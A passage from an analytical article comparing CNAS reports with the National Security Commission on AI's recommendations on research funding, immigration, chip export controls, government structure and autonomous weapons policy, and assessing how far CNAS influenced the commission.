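The commission withheld many of the papers that could show how it used CNAS's work, but both bodies made nearly all of their recommendations public. If the commission borrowed from CNAS, the best evidence would be a shared detail, such as an unusual proposal or a distinctive phrase. Broad agreement is much weaker evidence, because so much of what they agreed on was widely accepted in Washington.

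CNAS published its proposals in "The American AI Century" in December 2019. The commission published its own in quarterly memorandums in 2020 and in its final report in March 2021.

| Subject | CNAS | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | $25 billion a year for all federal AI research by fiscal 2025 | $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by fiscal 2026, plus $8 billion for defense by 2025 |
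| Visas | More H-1B work visas, and a new student visa tied to ten years of AI work | Twice as many employment-based green cards, including for AI doctoral graduates |
| Chipmaking equipment | Joint controls with allies on sales to China | Joint controls with the Netherlands and Japan on the most advanced machines |
| Domestic chip production | Incentives to retool existing plants, and a consortium with allies | About $30 billion over five years for microelectronics |
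| Computing for researchers | Larger cloud programs and tax incentives for donated computing | A single national research resource |
| Government hiring | Easier rehiring, short tours of service, scholarships | Special hiring rules, scholarships, a digital corps and an academy |
| Government structure | A subcommittee on AI standards and measurement | A White House technology council and a new funding agency |

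### Research funding

The two main figures, $25 billion and $32 billion, cover different spending. CNAS's $25 billion combines civilian and military research. CNAS put the fiscal 2020 level at about $5 billion, roughly $4 billion of it for defense, and asked for five times as much by fiscal 2025. It considered $25 billion affordable because that was less than 19 percent of the unclassified research money in the president's fiscal 2020 budget request.

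The commission's $32 billion was for non-defense research alone. In *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), NSCAI asked Congress to double this funding every year, from $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Annual doubling from that base would reach $32 billion in fiscal 2025, so the target works only if the first doubling comes in fiscal 2022, which makes the fiscal 2025 figure $16 billion. For military research, the commission wanted $8 billion a year by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, according to AIP.

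| Annual AI research funding, in billions | Starting level | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, all federal research | about $5 | $25 | no target |
| Commission, non-defense | about $1 | $16 | $32 |
| Commission, defense | about $1.5 | $8 | $8 |
| Commission, total | about $2.5 | $24 | $40 |

The two totals for fiscal 2025 are $1 billion apart, probably by coincidence. CNAS multiplied existing spending by five, while the commission's $24 billion was a step toward a much larger sum. They also started from different estimates of military research. These estimates may differ partly because the line between AI and autonomy is unclear. The Pentagon's fiscal 2021 request included $800 million for AI and another $1.7 billion for AI-enabled autonomy, according to NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020).

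The commission had a closer source than CNAS for the idea of doubling AI research funding. In February 2020, the White House proposed doubling non-defense AI research funding by 2022. A month later, the commission asked Congress to do so immediately, with the largest shares of the new money going to the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The commission also had its own evidence that, over five years, federal funding for computer science had grown by 12.7 percent while tenure-track university positions in the field had grown by 118 percent. CNAS had relied more on the long decline in all federal research spending as a share of the economy, from about 1.2 percent in 1976 to 0.7 percent in 2018.

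### Visas, hiring and computing

CNAS's most unusual immigration proposal, which the commission did not make, was an "F-prime" visa for foreign graduate students who agreed to work on AI in the United States for at least ten years after their degree. They would receive a conditional green card on graduating and could work for any American employer. CNAS considered this more targeted than the popular idea of stapling a green card to a diploma.

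VentureBeat reported that the commission recommended green cards for people who earned AI doctorates at accredited US universities, along with new visas for entrepreneurs and for makers of emerging technologies. CNAS had put more emphasis on the H-1B, a temporary work visa that Congress caps at 85,000 a year.

The two bodies agreed more closely on government hiring. Both wanted to build on the Cyber Excepted Service, a more flexible Pentagon personnel system, and on CyberCorps, which pays for students' education in return for government work. The commission made these proposals in March 2020, three months after CNAS. But both programs already existed, and the commission's workforce group had begun drafting its recommendations before the CNAS draft arrived. The commission later went further than CNAS by proposing a digital corps and an academy to train technologists for government.

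On computing, CNAS wanted the National Science Foundation to expand its cloud programs and Congress to reward companies that donated computing to universities. The commission wanted a single National AI Research Resource to give researchers and students computing, government data, training tools and technical support. It asked for $25 million for the first year of a pilot. The commission cited President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI, which had told agencies to improve access to data and computing. It also cited a similar proposal from 22 universities led by Stanford, but it did not cite CNAS for this recommendation.

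### Chips

The two groups' economic proposals match most closely on export controls for chipmaking equipment. CNAS reasoned that China needed foreign machines to build its own chip industry, and that companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 percent of the market. It recommended that the United States work with allies to broadly restrict sales of this equipment to China, but said controls on chips themselves should be rare and targeted.

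The commission's final report also focused on equipment. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan deny most licenses to sell China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

CNAS published first, and Scharre had sent his draft just before the commissioners in his working group were due to discuss export controls. But it is hard to credit CNAS with the commission's position, because the group's chair, Jason Matheny, had another source of advice. He had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, and its researchers were also recommending controls on chipmaking equipment by 2020.

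The plans for domestic chip production had less in common. CNAS suggested incentives to retool existing plants as a cheaper alternative to building new ones, which could cost up to $20 billion each. The commission's draft plan called for about $30 billion over five years for microelectronics, according to Defense Daily's *Commission Calls For Doubling AI R&D Spending*. By then, Congress had authorized chip subsidies in the defense act for fiscal 2021.

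### Work's national AI agency

At the task force's launch in 2018, Work favored a national AI agency. CNAS's "The American AI Century" instead recommended only a subcommittee on AI standards and a permanent effort to track AI progress worldwide.

The commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to coordinate policy and a National Technology Foundation to fund research. The foundation's budget would eventually reach $20 billion a year. Together, the two bodies would have done much of what a national agency might do, but the foundation would have covered eight fields, including biotechnology and energy. If Work's 2018 idea shaped this plan, he probably brought it to the commission himself, since the CNAS report did not contain it.

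### Autonomous weapons

"The American AI Century" contains little about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A more useful comparison is CNAS's *AI and International Stability*, which Horowitz and Scharre published on January 12, 2021. It came from CNAS's Carnegie-funded project on AI and international stability, not from the task force.

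In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of the final report, the commission reached four judgments:

1. Properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
2. The Pentagon's existing procedures are good enough to ensure that American systems are safe, reliable and lawful.
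3. There is little evidence that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The United States should not support a global ban.

The commission could have reached these views without the January 2021 paper. In it, Horowitz and Scharre set arms control aside as a separate subject and took no position on a ban. The commission had already argued for military autonomy in its interim report, which Breaking Defense (2019) predicted would be controversial in Congress.

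#### The argument over a ban

Human rights and arms control groups warned that fully autonomous weapons could not be trusted to obey the laws of war (Klare 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). Those laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

The commission answered that better target recognition could save lives. According to a study it cited, mistaken identification of targets led to about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The commission left human commanders to weigh civilian harm and argued that people who authorize an attack remain accountable even if a weapon completes the later steps alone.

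This leaves open how much a single authorization can cover. The commission accepted that a weapon operating for a long time in a city might need more frequent approval than one operating underwater, but it set no minimum frequency.

It gave three main reasons for opposing a ban:

- After years of UN talks, countries still had no agreed definition of the weapons.
- Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside weapons, which countries were unlikely to allow.
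- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a ban would mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law.

The difficulty of verification is a serious objection to a ban, but the commission did not apply it consistently. It recommended that nuclear powers promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions, while admitting that no one could verify this either. A likely reason is that the nuclear promise would only restate existing US policy, whereas a ban would take away weapons that the commission wanted the military to have.

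The commission's evidence for the second judgment was also weaker than it sounded. The commission wrote that the International Committee of the Red Cross had praised the US weapons review system, but the words it quoted, from a 2006 guide, only list the United States among eight countries that had shared their review procedures. The guide also predates the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which was issued in 2012.

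The commission softened its position slightly between its January 2021 draft and the final version. The draft said that a ban was not in the interest of the United States or of international security (NSCAI, 2021), while the final version says that it is not "currently" in their interest. Both versions allow for future verifiable limits on specific types of weapons.

In May 2021, the Red Cross committee took a position between the commission's and a complete ban. It called for binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

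In April 2021, Work published his own CNAS paper on how American forces should use weapons with autonomous functions, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. It came out after the final report, so it can't have been a source for chapter 4, though Work could have argued for the same views inside the commission.

#### Reducing the risk of accidental war

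Horowitz and Scharre wrote about confidence-building measures, steps rival countries take to lower the risk of a war neither wants. They described more than a dozen as ideas for further study and did not advocate any particular one. The commission recommended some of the same measures.

A separate group of arms control experts urged several of these recommendations on the commission at an informal meeting with its representatives on November 24, 2020, seven weeks before the CNAS paper came out. Klare reported that all of the experts' main proposals ended up in the final report in some form. The Arms Control Association organized the meeting and published Klare's article, so it had some interest in claiming credit, but the experts' proposals and the final report do overlap.

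| Measure | Horowitz and Scharre | Commission | Experts at the November 2020 meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Discussed | Recommended | Urged |
| Talks with rival powers | Discussed | Recommended with Russia and China | Urged with Russia and China |
| Automated "tripwires" against escalation | Absent | Suggested | Urged |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Discussed | Suggested | Not in Klare's account |
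| Visible markings on autonomous systems | Discussed | Absent | Not in Klare's account |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines | Discussed | Absent | Not in Klare's account |

Horowitz and Scharre gave more attention than the commission to the reasons a country might automate nuclear launch. A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want a system that retaliates automatically. If it gives up that system, it may be more tempted to attack first or to launch on a false alarm. The commission mentioned only in an endnote that some governments might have such reasons.

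In certain situations, the tripwires would stop a system from escalating a conflict without human approval. They appear in the experts' proposals and in chapter 4, but not in the CNAS paper, so the commission drew on more than CNAS.

#### The incidents agreement

A proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" is the best evidence that CNAS's work influenced the commission. Horowitz and Scharre modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous maneuvers by their navies and agreed to consult regularly. The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and ships operate near other countries' forces. Governments could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline.

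These rules avoid part of the verification problem, because a foreign navy can see whether an autonomous ship keeps its distance or fires first, even though it can't read the ship's code. This may help explain how the commission could support such rules while calling a ban unworkable.

The commission suggested that the United States, Russia and China develop an agreement with the same name, modeled on the same 1972 agreement, and it cited Horowitz and Scharre's paper. The citation was already in the January draft, which the commission discussed in public on January 25, less than two weeks after the paper appeared. Staff may have known about the paper in advance, since Horowitz and Scharre were both outside contributors to the final report.

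Still, the commission offered the agreement only as an example of what talks might produce. The comparison with 1972 also appeared outside CNAS. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had used it in a February 2020 article calling for similar measures between the United States and China. Horowitz and Scharre cited his article.

Two more of the chapter's 32 endnotes cite a CNAS author, Scharre, for his 2018 book *Army of None*. One supports the statement that American weapons have had autonomous functions for more than eight decades. The other accompanies the point that commanders must weigh civilian harm themselves. The January draft of chapter 3, on AI and warfare, also cited a book by Horowitz and congressional testimony by the CNAS researcher Elsa Kania. These citations show that staff used CNAS authors as authorities on military AI, but most of the citations support background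 points.

### Common sources

Much of the remaining agreement comes from earlier government policy. Both bodies cited the February 2019 executive order, which had already called for research investment, technical standards, worker training and international cooperation. They also drew on the Defense Innovation Board's ethics principles, which the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. CNAS suggested the principles as a model for the whole government, while the commission treated them as evidence that the Pentagon would use autonomous weapons lawfully.

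Some of these shared sources came from the same small group of people. The commission relied heavily on the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Scharre had helped to draft, when it judged the Pentagon's procedures adequate. His influence on that part of chapter 4 therefore predates the task force by six years.

The same is true of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study for Harvard's Belfer Center by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. They called for more funding for basic AI research and for a study of which military uses the United States should try to restrict by treaty. Allen later became a task force researcher. He and Chan had written the study for Matheny, then an intelligence official, so Matheny knew these arguments before either body existed.

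### What became of the shared proposals

The federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. This was roughly three times the 2020 level but only about a fifth of the commission's $16 billion target for that year.

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. The American rules on chips went further than the rare, targeted controls that CNAS had recommended. Congress also provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

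The Pentagon included a commitment to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as the commission had asked. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover other autonomous weapons.
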